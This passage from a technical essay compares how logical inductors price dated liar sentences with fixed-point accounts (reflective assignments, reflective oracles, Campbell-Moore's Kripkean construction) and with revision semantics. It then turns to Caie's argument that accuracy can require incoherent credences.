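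Traders in P′ have enough time to compute P_n(φ_n) and so to find out whether φ_n is true. The price P′_n(φ_n) therefore approaches 1 when φ_n is true and 0 when it is false. There is no paradox, because φ_n concerns the prices of P and not those of P′. Meanwhile P_n(φ_n) tends to 1/2, so on late days the two markets and their average look like this:

| | Price in P | Price in P′ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
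| φ_n is true | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| φ_n is false | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

An efficient trader can exploit the averaged market because the price is near 3/4 when the sentence is true and near 1/4 when it is false. The trader buys a share at the higher price or sells one at the lower price, waits for the deductive process to settle the sentence, and repeats, earning about 25 cents each round. Its orders can change gradually between the two prices, so it doesn't need a sharp test. The same strategy works with unequal weights. If P has weight w, the prices are near 1 − w/2 and w/2, and the trader earns about w/2 a round.

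The proof depends on P′ having much more computing power than P. A commenter on the post asks whether averages would still be logical inductors if the traders in each market could see the other market's prices.

The same proof does not work for limiting prices, because both inductors eventually price every φ_n at its truth value. In a follow-up, *SamEisenstat comments on The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, SamEisenstat argued by counting that the set of limits is not convex either. Suppose two inductors have limiting prices of 0.25 and 0.75 for "Peano arithmetic is consistent". Weighted averages of their limits can give this sentence any price in between, so there are uncountably many such averages. There are only countably many programs, so most of these averages are not the limit of any logical inductor. SamEisenstat considers the case of rational or computable weights more interesting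 and leaves it open.

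## Comparison with fixed-point semantics

The price of χ_n on day n is the number the algorithm outputs, so a sentence about that price has a truth value before anyone forms an opinion about it. Logicians who study self-referential probability usually start without such an algorithm. They add a symbol for "the probability of" to the language, and sentences containing it are neither true nor false until someone interprets the symbol.

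An interpretation must assign probabilities to all sentences, including those that contain the probability symbol, and these probabilities affect which sentences about probability are true. Fixed-point semantics therefore requires an interpretation that stays the same when it is used to evaluate the sentences. Two of the accounts below give the liar the same probability as the inductor does, the threshold p. In an account based on Saul Kripke's approach, the liar has no single probability.

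### An assignment that is right about itself

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for such an interpretation in their 2013 draft *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They start from a theory T, such as the standard axioms of set theory, and add a symbol P to its language. An assignment Pr gives a number to every sentence of the enlarged language. Pr must be coherent, which means that the models of T (the structures in which its axioms hold) can be weighted so that Pr(φ) is the total weight of the models where φ is true.

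The assignment should also be right about itself. The reflection principle requires, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Here Pr is the actual assignment, and P is the symbol for it inside the language. If Pr(φ) = 0.75, the assignment must give probability 1 to the claim that P(φ) is between 0.7 and 0.8, and to the claim that it is between 0.749 and 0.751. It need not give probability 1 to the claim that P(φ) is exactly 0.75.

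Let G be a liar without a date, provably equivalent to "P(G) < 0.8". *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a detailed commentary on the draft, derives its probability from two cases:

- Suppose Pr(G) is below 0.8, for example 0.7. This is between 0.6 and 0.8, so the assignment is certain that P(G) is below 0.8. It is then certain of G, and Pr(G) is 1, a contradiction.
- Suppose Pr(G) is above 0.8, for example 0.9. The assignment is then certain that P(G) is above 0.8, so Pr(G) is 0, again a contradiction.

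The only remaining value is 0.8, which is consistent with the principle. Every open interval around 0.8 contains numbers on both sides of it, so the principle does not require the assignment to give probability 1 to P(G) being on a particular side. By the same argument, a liar sentence with threshold p has probability p.

The inductor's proof uses the same two cases, but it relies on traders where the proof for the static assignment relies on the reflection principle. That principle applies at every distance from the threshold, however small, so the liar's probability equals p exactly, whereas the price of χ_n only tends to p.

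In the static case, however, the probability of 0.8 rests on consistency alone. Pr(G) is exactly 0.8, so "P(G) < 0.8" is false if P is read as a name for Pr, yet the assignment gives it a probability of 0.8. A liar that uses "at most 0.8" instead of "below 0.8" also gets 0.8, by the same two cases, although it is true on this reading. For the dated liars, Recurring Unbiasedness connects the price to the share of true sentences in a sequence, but a single sentence without a date has no such share.

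### Infinitesimal errors

The static assignment must also give probability 1 to a false statement about itself. Let λ be equivalent to "P(λ) < 1". By the case for values below the threshold, Pr(λ) must be 1, so the assignment gives probability 1 to "P(λ) < 1". By the reflection principle, it also gives probability 1 to "P(λ) > 0.9", "P(λ) > 0.99", and so on. No real number is below 1 and above all of these bounds, so the assignment must put all its weight on models where P(λ) falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than 1/k for every ordinary positive whole number k.

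*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent assignment that obeys the reflection principle over Peano arithmetic, or over a consistent extension of it, gives probability zero to any set of standard theories. In a standard theory, the arithmetic is that of the ordinary whole numbers, and P approximates a real-valued function as closely as one likes.

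Campbell-Moore points out a related defect. For some property F, the construction gives probability 1 to the statement "there is a number with property F" but, for every n, gives probability 0 to the statement that one of the numbers from 0 to n has the property. For example, it gives probability 1 to the claim that the sentence λ has P(λ) below 1 − 1/k for some whole number k, but probability 0 to this claim for each particular k.

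A logical inductor can price the dated version of λ without infinitesimals, because the price can fall short of 1 by a small real amount that shrinks as the days pass.

The assignment also cannot be certain of its own reflection principle. *Walkthrough* reports that such certainty leads to a contradiction, and λ again shows why. An assignment certain of both the principle and its own coherence would also be certain that P(λ) is 1 and λ is false, since both follow. Pr(λ) would then be 0, but the principle requires it to be 1.

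### Existence and computability

Christiano and co-authors use Kakutani's theorem on set-valued maps to prove that a reflective assignment exists. For each coherent assignment Q, they define F(Q) as the set of coherent assignments that are certain of every claim "a < P(φ) < b" for which Q(φ) is between a and b. An assignment Pr obeys the reflection principle exactly when it is a member of F(Pr).

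Kakutani's theorem guarantees such an assignment if F meets a few conditions. The set F(Q) is never empty, because interpreting the symbol P as Q in a model of T makes the whole list true. A mixture of two members is also a member, since both assign probability 1 to the same claims. The last condition is that if assignments Q_1, Q_2, … converge to Q, and members R_1, R_2, … of F(Q_1), F(Q_2), … converge to R, then R must belong to F(Q).

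This step depends on the intervals being open. If Q(φ) is strictly between a and b, then Q_i(φ) is too for all sufficiently large i. For those i, R_i assigns probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b", and so the limit R does too. The step would fail with exact values, because the Q_i(φ) could converge to 0.8 without any of them equalling 0.8. The restriction to open intervals therefore serves the same purpose as the requirement that traders respond continuously to prices.

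No program can compute an assignment of this kind. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* explains why with an argument that applies to any coherent assignment over a theory such as Peano arithmetic. Suppose a program could approximate every probability as closely as desired. We could run it on a sentence until the approximation excluded either 0 or 1. A provable sentence has probability 1 and a refutable one has probability 0, so the program would separate all the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

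The same post constructs a reflective assignment that is computable with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether any given program ever stops. Equivalently, an ordinary program can produce guesses that converge to the right probabilities, but it can't determine when a guess is close enough. In this construction, P is a formula of arithmetic that defines the assignment, so no new symbol is needed.

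The construction achieves this by limiting what T can prove about the assignment. The defining procedure first searches for a proof in T that some finite pattern of its own outputs is impossible. If it found one, it would output that pattern. A consistent T therefore contains no such proof, and so can prove hardly anything specific about the assignment. The post acknowledges that this weakens the construction's main potential use, since an agent would want to reason about its own probabilities. By contrast, Peano arithmetic can prove what a logical inductor's price is on any given day, because the proof can follow the algorithm's computation.

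### Oracles that answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, replace sentences with programs. Their programs can toss coins and can also consult an oracle O. The query O(M, p) asks whether program M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, and M may itself consult the same oracle. For programs that are sure to stop and output 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions:

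- if M outputs 1 with a probability above p, then O(M, p) is 1
- if M outputs 1 with a probability below p, then O(M, p) is 0

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chances. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists.

With a reflective oracle, the liar becomes a program M that queries O(M, 0.5) and outputs the opposite of the result. The oracle returns 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, returns 0 if the probability is below 0.5, and may randomize only if it is exactly 0.5. It can therefore return 1 half the time and 0 half the time, and M then outputs 1 half the time. Now suppose the threshold is 0.8. If M output 1 with probability above 0.8, the oracle would always return 1 and M would always output 0. If the probability were below 0.8, the oracle would always return 0 and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory,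 so M outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.8, and the oracle returns 1 with probability 0.2.

The probability p is now the chance of a random event. Calls to the oracle are independent, so if we run the liar program many times, the share of runs that output 1 converges to 0.8. For the dated liars, Recurring Unbiasedness guarantees only that the share of true sentences keeps returning to 0.8. Independence also means that a second program can't learn which answer M received by asking the oracle about M, since it gets a fresh random answer. A bettor in a market, by contrast, sees the price that decides whether χ_n is true.

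A program M that calls O(M, 0.8) and outputs the answer is a truth-teller. It can output 1 with probability 0, 0.8 or 1, and these are also the three possible limit points for the price of a dated truth-teller. In both settings, the rules alone do not determine which value occurs.

Fallenstein and colleagues designed the oracles for game theory, where each player must predict opponents who are predicting that player. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both could predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices would be consistent, much as in the loop of two sentences where one confirms and the other reverses. Players who use a reflective oracle choose heads half the time. In general, the players' probabilities of making each choice form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no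 player gains by deviating alone, exactly when the oracle meets the two conditions for the queries they make. If a game has several equilibria, different oracles select different ones.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to model players who learn about each other during repeated play. Such players need a "grain of truth", meaning their initial beliefs give some weight to what the others actually do. The paper constructs a class of strategies with this property and shows that the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. Some reflective oracles, though not all, are computable in the limit, which makes them "at least distantly plausible" as a model of real reasoners, according to the paper.

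The paper describes the assumption that all players use the same oracle as harder to justify. Suppose two drivers need to choose the same side of the road. With one oracle both drive on the left, and with another both drive on the right, so drivers who consult different oracles may collide. The liar program doesn't have this problem, because every reflective oracle gives it the same probability.

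### A gap in place of a number

Campbell-Moore's construction extends Kripke's theory of truth, which evaluates sentences in stages and leaves some without a truth value. The construction uses a set of possible worlds, and in each world the agent has a probability distribution over the worlds.

Campbell-Moore illustrates the setting with an urn that holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. There is one world for each colour. If the ball is blue or red, the agent gives the blue and red worlds probability 1/2 each. The first stage determines whether "the ball is blue" is true in each world. The second does the same for "the probability that the ball is blue is 1/2", which is true in the blue and red worlds. The third determines whether she is certain of that probability.

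Some sentences may still be open at a given stage, so the rule for probability has to allow for them to become true or false later. The sentence "φ has probability at least α" becomes true if the worlds where φ is already true have a total probability of at least α. It becomes false if the worlds where φ is already false have a total probability above 1 − α, since φ's probability could then never reach α. Otherwise it stays open. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, and φ is true in one, false in another and open in the third. Then "at least 0.3" is true and "at least 0.7" is false, but "at least 0.5" stays open until φ becomes true or false in the third world.

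Each stage keeps all earlier verdicts and may add new ones. The process continues, beyond all the finite stages if necessary, until another stage adds nothing. The evaluation at that point is a fixed point.

Let π be a liar sentence equivalent to "it is not the case that π has probability at least 1/2". At the start, π is open in every world, so the rule does not determine whether its probability is at least 1/2, and π stays open. The next round begins from the same position, so π never becomes true or false. Its probability has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, but no specific value between them.

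Other fixed points, which start with some verdicts already in place, do not help an agent who knows her own probabilities. Her probabilities are the same in all the worlds she considers possible, so π has the same status in each of them. If π were true in those worlds, its probability would be 1, which would make it false. If it were false, its probability would be 0, which would make it true. The same two cases lead to the threshold in the other accounts, but here π can remain open, so the contradictions create a truth-value gap.

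Campbell-Moore extends this partial evaluation to a final, classical interpretation, which counts every open claim of the form "φ has probability at least α" as false. The claim that π has probability at least 1/2 is therefore false, which makes π true. But "π has probability below 1/2" is also false, because it requires the negation of π to have probability above 1/2, and that claim is open too. So a liar worded with "below" would be false, while π, which is worded with "not at least", is true. The two wordings are equivalent for an inductor's prices.

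The classical interpretation still has to avoid the clash with introspection. The sentence π does not have probability at least 1/2 in this interpretation, and a naive introspection principle would require the agent to be certain of this, and hence of π. Campbell-Moore's principle requires certainty only if the truth predicate applies to the claim about probability. The predicate applies to claims that the fixed point evaluates as true, and the fixed point leaves this one open, so the principle does not require the agent to be certain of π. For claims that the fixed point settles, introspection is exact, provided the agent knows her own probabilities in the underlying worlds.

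Because of the gap, probabilities no longer obey all the classical axioms. If π is open, so is "π or not π", because the evaluation scheme makes a disjunction true only when one of its parts is true. This logical truth therefore does not have probability 1. In a logical inductor, by contrast, the price of "χ_n or not χ_n" tends to 1, as it does for any other tautology. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) also develops a variant with a different evaluation scheme, related to imprecise probabilities, in which a set of probability functions represents an agent's beliefs.

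MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), which excerpts a draft by Christiano and co-authors, objects that a language with gaps has no predicate for being undefined, and that many sentences of interest become undefined along with the paradoxes. Campbell-Moore can reply that sentences grounded in ordinary facts, such as those about the urn, still get definite probabilities. But the objection still has some force for general claims. For example, "No sentence and its negation both have probability 1" also covers π, so it stays open at the fixed point. The gap also doesn't help someone who has to quote a price for π.

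### Balancing prices and interpreting a predicate

The accounts differ on several points besides the value of the liar.

| | Logical inductor | Reflective assignment | Reflective oracle | Kripkean construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar with threshold p | Price tends to p | Probability exactly p | Outputs 1 with chance exactly p | Range from 0 to 1 |
| Truth | Classical | Classical in each model | Each run outputs 0 or 1 | Partial, then made classical |
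| Time | New prices every day | Static | Static chances, new draw at each call | Static, reached in stages |
| Computability | Each day's prices are computable | Never computable, sometimes with a halting oracle | Some are computable in the limit | Not computable even with a halting oracle |
| Introspection | Accurate outside a shrinking margin | Exact for open intervals | Exact except at equality | Exact for settled claims |

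The Kripkean construction is the hardest to compute because its first stage already assigns the correct truth value to every sentence of ordinary arithmetic, which even a program with a halting oracle cannot do.

A logical inductor's algorithm also searches for something close to a fixed point, but of a different kind. Each day it looks for prices at which the traders' orders balance. This search depends only on how the orders respond to prices, not on what χ_n means, so it would find the same price if χ_n were about the weather and the orders were the same. The next day there are new orders, which may not balance at those prices. In fixed-point semantics, the evaluation depends on what the sentences mean, and the result is a single interpretation meant to be permanent.

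The closest counterpart to such an interpretation in a logical inductor is its list of limiting prices, which is also static, coherent and computable in the limit. The undated liar μ, equivalent to "the limiting price of μ is below one half", therefore resembles G more closely than the dated liars do. But the limiting price of μ need not be one half. In the market where an extra trader holds μ near 0.25, the limiting price is below one half, and the reflection principle of Christiano and co-authors would require the claim that it is below one half to have probability 1. That claim is equivalent to μ, so its limiting price is only 0.25. The inductor's limiting prices can thus violate the reflection principle, even though its daily prices for dated liars tend to the number the principle requires.

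## Comparison with revision semantics

If every sentence must be true or false, no interpretation of a truth predicate can apply to exactly the true sentences, because the ordinary liar sentence is true exactly when the predicate does not apply to it. Kripke responded by leaving some sentences without a truth value. Revision semantics keeps classical logic and gives up the search for a fixed point, an interpretation that evaluation leaves unchanged. It starts with a guess, applies the evaluation rule repeatedly, and studies the resulting sequence of interpretations. When the language also has a symbol for probability, a liar sentence can be defined by a threshold on its own probability. Whether its probability approaches that threshold depends on how each stage updates the probabilities.

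### Guess, evaluate, repeat

Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta independently conceived revision theory and published it in 1982, and Nuel Belnap developed it further with Gupta. A revision begins with a hypothesis about which sentences are true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) explains. If "true" applies to exactly those sentences, every sentence of the language has an ordinary truth value, including those containing the word "true". The sentences that come out true form the next hypothesis, and the process repeats.

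Suppose the first hypothesis counts the liar, "This sentence is not true", as not true. The liar is then true under that hypothesis, so the second hypothesis counts it as true. Under the second hypothesis it is false, and its value keeps alternating forever. A truth-teller, "This sentence is true", keeps whichever value the first hypothesis gave it.

Other self-referential sentences settle down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three sentences:

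- A: "B is true or C is true"
- B: "A is true"
- C: "A is not true"

Whatever the initial guess, exactly one of B and C is true after one revision, so A is true after two. From the third revision on, A and B are true and C is false. Informal reasoning gives the same answer, whereas most accounts with truth-value gaps leave all three sentences undecided.

### Two rules for updating probabilities

The undated liar sentence G is provably equivalent to "P(G) < 0.8". A hypothesis has to assign a number to P(G), and a revision rule has to turn G's truth value at one stage into a number for P(G) at the next.

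One simple rule sets the new probability of a sentence to its previous truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false. If P(G) starts at 0, it is below 0.8, so G is true and P(G) becomes 1. Then G is false and P(G) returns to 0. The liar sentence G is true at every second stage, and the same would happen with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.99, because 0 and 1 are on opposite sides of any threshold between them.

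The relative-frequency rule sets the new probability to the share of all stages so far at which the sentence was true. If P(G) again starts at 0, the first stages are:

| Stage | P(G) | G at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | True |
| 1 | 1 | False |
| 2 | 0.50 | True |
| 3 | 0.67 | True |
| 4 | 0.75 | True |
| 5 | 0.80 | False |
| 6 | 0.67 | True |
| 7 | 0.71 | True |
| 8 | 0.75 | True |
| 9 | 0.78 | True |
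| 10 | 0.80 | False |

G is true at four of the five stages before stage 5. That share is exactly 0.8, not below it, so G is false at stage 5. From then on, G is false at every fifth stage and true at the four in between.

To see that the share tends to the threshold, let r_n be the value of P(G) at stage n, and let t_n be 1 if G is true at that stage and 0 if it is false. For n ≥ 1,

r_(n+1) = r_n + (t_n − r_n)/(n + 1).

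While the share is below 0.8, G is true and the share rises. It can't stay below 0.8 forever, because it would then tend to 1. It can't stay at or above 0.8 forever either, because G would then always be false and the share would tend to 0. The share therefore keeps crossing the threshold, and because it changes by at most 1/(n + 1) at stage n, it overshoots by less and less. The argument works for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Campbell-Moore (2019) states the general result in *Limits in the Revision Theory* and notes that it holds whether the liar is worded with "below" or "at most".

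### Which rule the logicians use

In *On the Probabilistic Convention T*, Leitgeb (2008) requires that, in a language with a truth predicate, a sentence and the claim that it is true receive the same degree of belief. The claim that the ordinary liar is true is equivalent to the liar's negation, so the liar's probability must equal 1 minus itself, which makes it one half. Leitgeb obtains such probabilities from a revision sequence by taking the share of the first n stages at which a sentence is true and letting n grow. Because this liar refers to its own truth rather than its own probability, it contains no threshold for the one half to match.

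Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2019), in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, also measure a revision sequence from outside. The sentences in their sequence are about truth, and the logicians use probabilities to summarize how often each one was true. They only sketch how a probability symbol could be added to the language itself.

These shares do not always converge. Campbell-Moore and colleagues construct a sentence whose truth value switches only at stages 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on. Each run between switches is twice as long as everything before it, so the share of true stages is at least 2/3 at the end of a true run and at most 1/3 at the end of a false one. Leitgeb handles such cases with a Banach limit, which assigns a value to every bounded sequence. This value equals the ordinary limit when one exists and does not change if the sequence is shifted by one place.

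In the table's rule, the share of true stages feeds back into the sentences. Campbell-Moore uses this rule in *Limits in the Revision Theory* and credits it to later work by Leitgeb. Campbell-Moore's thesis studies both this rule and one based on possible worlds, in which a sentence's new probability is the total weight of the worlds where it was true at the previous stage. With only one world, the possible-worlds rule is the rule that copies the previous truth value.

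The relative-frequency rule cannot give a coin a probability of one half of landing heads. The facts about the coin stay the same throughout the revision, so "The coin lands heads" is either true at every stage or false at every stage, and the rule gives it a probability of 1 or 0. Campbell-Moore concludes that the rule yields a kind of semantic probability, a measure of how true a sentence is, rather than a degree of belief. The rule also cannot represent two people with different opinions.

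The possible-worlds rule can handle the coin, with one world for heads and one for tails, but it doesn't bring G's probability to the threshold. If an agent knows her own probabilities, G has the same truth value in every world she considers possible, so its next probability is 1 or 0, and it alternates between the two as before.

### Stages after infinitely many stages

A revision sequence continues past the finite stages. Suppose the first hypothesis counts nothing as true, and consider the sentences "0 = 0 is true", "'0 = 0 is true' is true", and so on. The nth sentence is true only from stage n on, so "All of them are true" is false at every finite stage, although it ought to be true. Revision theorists therefore add a limit stage, ω, after all the finite ones, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, followed by another limit stage, ω·2.

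A limit stage has no stage immediately before it to revise, so it needs its own rule. The standard requirement is that a sentence whose value has settled keeps that value. The founders of the theory disagreed about sentences that have not settled. Herzberger counted them as not true, Gupta at first returned them to their values in the initial hypothesis, and Belnap allowed any choice, which may differ from one limit to the next.

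For probabilities, the standard requirement is too weak. The value of P(G) tends to 0.8 but never stops changing, so the requirement would allow a value of 0.3 at stage ω. Campbell-Moore strengthens it by requiring that every closed property that holds from some earlier stage on also holds at stage ω. A property is closed if the limit of values that have it must also have it. "At least 0.79 and at most 0.81" is closed, but "below 0.8" is not, because numbers below 0.8 can converge to 0.8. For any closed interval around 0.8, however narrow, P(G) stays inside it from some finite stage on, so P(G) must be exactly 0.8 at stage ω.

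This makes G false at stage ω, since 0.8 is not below 0.8. Campbell-Moore's example is a liar worded "at most 1/2", which is true at stage ω, since 1/2 is at most 1/2. The reflective assignment of Christiano and co-authors had a similar mismatch. The mismatch remains in a static assignment, but in a revision sequence stage ω is one more hypothesis to revise.

The share of true stages has no obvious definition when there are infinitely many, so Campbell-Moore restarts the count at each limit. G is false at ω, so its value at ω + 1 is 0. The next values are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. G is false again when the value reaches 4/5, and the values after that tend to 0.8 once more.

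The restart means that at the first stage after a limit, the count covers only one stage, so every sentence has a probability of 0 or 1. Campbell-Moore expects that a better definition could avoid this awkward side effect.

It also causes a problem at ω², the limit of ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on. P(G) drops to 0 just after each of these limits, so even the bound "at least 1/4" keeps failing on the way to ω², and the rule permits a value of 0 there. The thesis fixes this by ignoring finitely many stages after each limit, which brings the value back to 0.8.

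Campbell-Moore proves that some hypothesis always meets the strengthened requirement. It also obeys the finite axioms of probability, because obeying them is a closed property. Conditions involving infinitely many sentences can still fail. If the language has a truth predicate, there is a sequence of sentences that each have probability 1 at every limit stage, even though the claim that at least one of them is false also has probability 1.

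The rule that copies the previous truth value behaves differently at a limit. After the start, P(G) is always 0 or 1. Being equal to 0 or 1 is a closed property, so the value at ω must also be 0 or 1, and either is allowed. Campbell-Moore concedes that one half might better summarize such flipping. A Banach limit does give one half, because shifting the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … by one place replaces each value x with 1 − x, and the shift cannot change the limit. But it gives one half for every threshold, so the choice of limit does not recover the 0.8.

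Campbell-Moore and colleagues avoid restarting the count by taking finite samples from anywhere in the transfinite sequence. They calculate the share of stages in each sample at which a sentence is true, and assign the sentence probability r if that share is close to r in enough samples. An ultrafilter determines which collections of samples count as enough, and exactly one of any collection and its complement does. If the ultrafilter favours samples made up of long unbroken runs, the ordinary liar gets probability one half.

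### One liar revised, many liars priced

Revision with relative frequencies and logical induction both proceed in steps, and in both the liar's value converges to p. Neither convergence theorem follows from the other, but both proofs show that the value cannot stay clearly above or below p. In a revision sequence, averaging moves the value back toward p, while in the market, traders would profit if it stayed away from p.

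Matching stages with days is only an analogy. The revision process evaluates the same sentence G at stages 5 and 6 and gets different answers. On days 5 and 6, the inductor prices two different sentences, χ_5 and χ_6, each with a fixed truth value. The revision share therefore summarizes how one sentence's value changes across stages, while an inductor's price estimates how likely it is that a sentence is true, which a long enough computation would reveal.

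We can test the analogy by building a market that uses the relative-frequency rule. It prices each of its own dated liars at the share of earlier ones that were true, starting with a price of 0. Its prices are the numbers in the table, and they tend to 0.8. The share of its dated liars that are true also converges to 0.8. This is stronger than what is known for a logical inductor, where Recurring Unbiasedness guarantees only that the share keeps returning to 0.8.

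Yet this market is not a logical inductor. Every fifth dated liar is false but costs exactly 80 cents, so a trader can exploit the market by selling every fifth one.

The two methods also approach the threshold of 0.8 at different speeds. At stage 1,001, just after a false stage, the revision share is still about 0.0008 below the threshold. On a late enough day n, an inductor's price for χ_n is within 2^−n of 0.8.

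A logical inductor can also price claims about the revision sequence itself. The sentence "G is true at stage n of the revision" is a simple arithmetical claim that anyone who has noticed the cycle of five can decide at once. The inductor's price for it on day n therefore tends to 0 along the multiples of five and to 1 along the other days. The price does not settle at 0.8, because the sentence is not about the inductor's own price and traders can easily exploit the pattern.

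The two approaches also differ on truth-tellers. Consider the relative-frequency rule for a sentence equivalent to "my probability is above 0.8". If the initial guess is 0.9, the sentence is true at stage 0, and its share is 1 from stage 1 on. If the initial guess is 0.5, the share is 0 from stage 1 on. The limit therefore depends on the initial guess and is never 0.8. For a logical inductor, the argument about truth-tellers leaves open a limit of 0.8 as well as 0 and 1.

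Revision also starts from the standard model of arithmetic, so every purely arithmetical sentence has its correct truth value at stage 0 and a probability of 1 or 0 from stage 1 on. The claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 is therefore never uncertain, whereas logical induction is meant to explain uncertainty about such claims. No program can carry out even the first revision for all sentences, although the values for G are easy to work out by hand.

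The two approaches differ most clearly at the limit. In a revision sequence with relative frequencies, stage ω assigns the undated liar a value exactly equal to its threshold. The logical inductor's undated liar, μ, may have a limiting price that differs from its threshold, and no later stage revises that price.

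## Whether the threshold price is a rational credence

A logical inductor's price for a late dated liar with threshold 0.8 is about 0.8, because traders would profit if it settled anywhere else. It doesn't follow that 0.8 is the right degree of belief. If the aim of belief is to be as close to the truth as possible, other credences do better.

### Scoring the dated liar

A common measure of inaccuracy is squared error, (t − x)², where x is the credence and t is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The credence has no effect on whether most sentences are true, but it does affect the dated liar χ_n. A credence below 0.8 makes χ_n true, so the error is (1 − x)², which falls towards 0.04 as x rises towards 0.8. A credence of 0.8 or more makes χ_n false, so the error is x², which is at least 0.64. By this measure, the best credence is therefore just below 0.8, such as 0.7999.

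The inductor's prices are also about 0.8, but they fall on both sides of the threshold. When 80 percent of its dated liars are true, its average error is

0.8 · 0.04 + 0.2 · 0.64 = 0.16.

A forecaster who always stayed just below the threshold would have a quarter of this error on its own dated liars. To see where the difference comes from, let s be the share of true sentences. If every credence is about 0.8, the average error is about

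(s − 0.8)² + s(1 − s).

The first term measures bias and the second measures how much the outcomes vary. The inductor has no bias when s is 0.8, so its whole error of 0.16 comes from the variation. The steering forecaster scores better because it makes every sentence true, which removes the variation. Its error of 0.04 is all bias, since it still gives these sentences a probability of only 80 percent.

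The advantage of steering depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Best price for steering | Error when steering | Inductor's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Exactly 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 or just below | About 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | Just below 0.8 | About 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | Just below 0.95 | About 0.0025 | 0.0475 |

At a threshold of one half, steering improves the score if we score both the liar sentence and its negation, but not if we score the liar sentence alone. A philosophical argument against coherence is based on this gain.

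### Caie's argument

Campbell-Moore adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss promotes only people who seem to lack confidence, and Alice cannot fake a lack of confidence. She will get the promotion exactly when her credence that she will get it is not at least 1/2. The sentence π from the Kripkean construction has the same structure, since it is true exactly when its probability is not at least 1/2.

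In "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013), Michael Caie uses such sentences to argue that a rational agent may have to violate the probability axioms. As Campbell-Moore presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Belief aims at accuracy, so a rational agent adopts the most accurate credences available.
2. Average squared error is an acceptable measure of inaccuracy.
3. We should score credences only in the world that would be actual if the agent had them.
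4. The agent's credence in π determines whether π is true.
5. The most accurate credences are therefore 1/2 in π and 1 in its negation.
6. These add up to 1.5, so they are incoherent.

The fifth step relies on the fact that a credence of 1/2 in π makes π false. If an agent has that credence and gives the negation of π credence 1, her errors are 1/4 for π and 0 for its negation, an average of 1/8. An agent with coherent credences has an average error of at least 1/4, and she reaches that minimum by giving both sentences credence 1/2.

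The third step is the controversial one. Under James Joyce's 1998 accuracy argument for the probability axioms, credences are instead irrational if some alternative is more accurate in every possible world. Caie's pair fails this test, since credences of 1/4 in π and 3/4 in its negation have an average error of 1/16 instead of 1/8 if π is false, and 9/16 instead of 5/8 if π is true. But an agent who switched to them would make π true, so her error would rise from 1/8 to 9/16.

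A logical inductor cannot follow Caie's advice. For a threshold of 0.8, the most accurate prices are just under 80 cents for χ_n and zero for its negation. These add up to less than a dollar, so an arbitrage trader could exploit them.

### What else the rule would require

Campbell-Moore replied to Caie in 2015 and extended the reply in a 2016 thesis. Campbell-Moore applies the rule in the third step to other self-referential sentences and finds that following it means giving up more than coherence.

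Caie's rule of adopting the most accurate credence conflicts with introspection. Let δ be the claim that δ has probability at most 1/2. The most accurate credence in δ is exactly 1/2, which makes δ true. The agent's credence is then at most 1/2, but she is only 50 percent confident that it is. Caie's other argument against the probability axioms was that they conflict with introspection, so the same objection applies to his rule.

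The rule can also require different credences in two trivially equivalent sentences. Benja Fallenstein pointed out that if we score π together with such a variant, the most accurate credences are 1/2 in π and 0 in the variant. If we allow credences outside the range from 0 to 1, the rule sometimes recommends a negative one. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own credence is above −1/4 and below 1/2. A credence of −1/4 makes the sentence false and is 1/4 away from the resulting truth value, 0. Every other credence is further from the truth value it results in. We could ban negative credences, but Campbell-Moore notes that accuracy would then no longer justify the ban.

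The advice may also depend on how we measure error. Campbell-Moore gives a sentence that is true if its credence is at most 0.5, or if its credence is at most 0.6 and its negation's is at least 0.2. There are two serious candidates, and both make the sentence true:

| Credence in the sentence | Credence in its negation | Sum of absolute errors | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
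| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

The first pair scores better on absolute error, and the second on squared error. Joyce's criterion, by contrast, supports the probability axioms for a wide class of measures. The objection has less force against the dated liar alone, because with a threshold of 0.8, a credence just below 0.8 scores best on any measure that grows with distance from the truth and treats truth and falsehood alike.

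Caie's rule has these undesirable consequences, but someone who cares only about accuracy could accept them. Campbell-Moore proposes that an agent should instead judge possible credences using the credences she already has. Under this rule, an agent who knows her own credences exactly has no stable credence in π, because whatever credence she has, she prefers a different one. Agents whose beliefs are sets of probability functions can have stable states.

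A logical inductor is close to stable under this rule because it doesn't know its own prices exactly. On a late day it gives χ_n a probability of about 0.8, so its expected squared error for announcing a number y is about

0.8 · (1 − y)² + 0.2 · y²,

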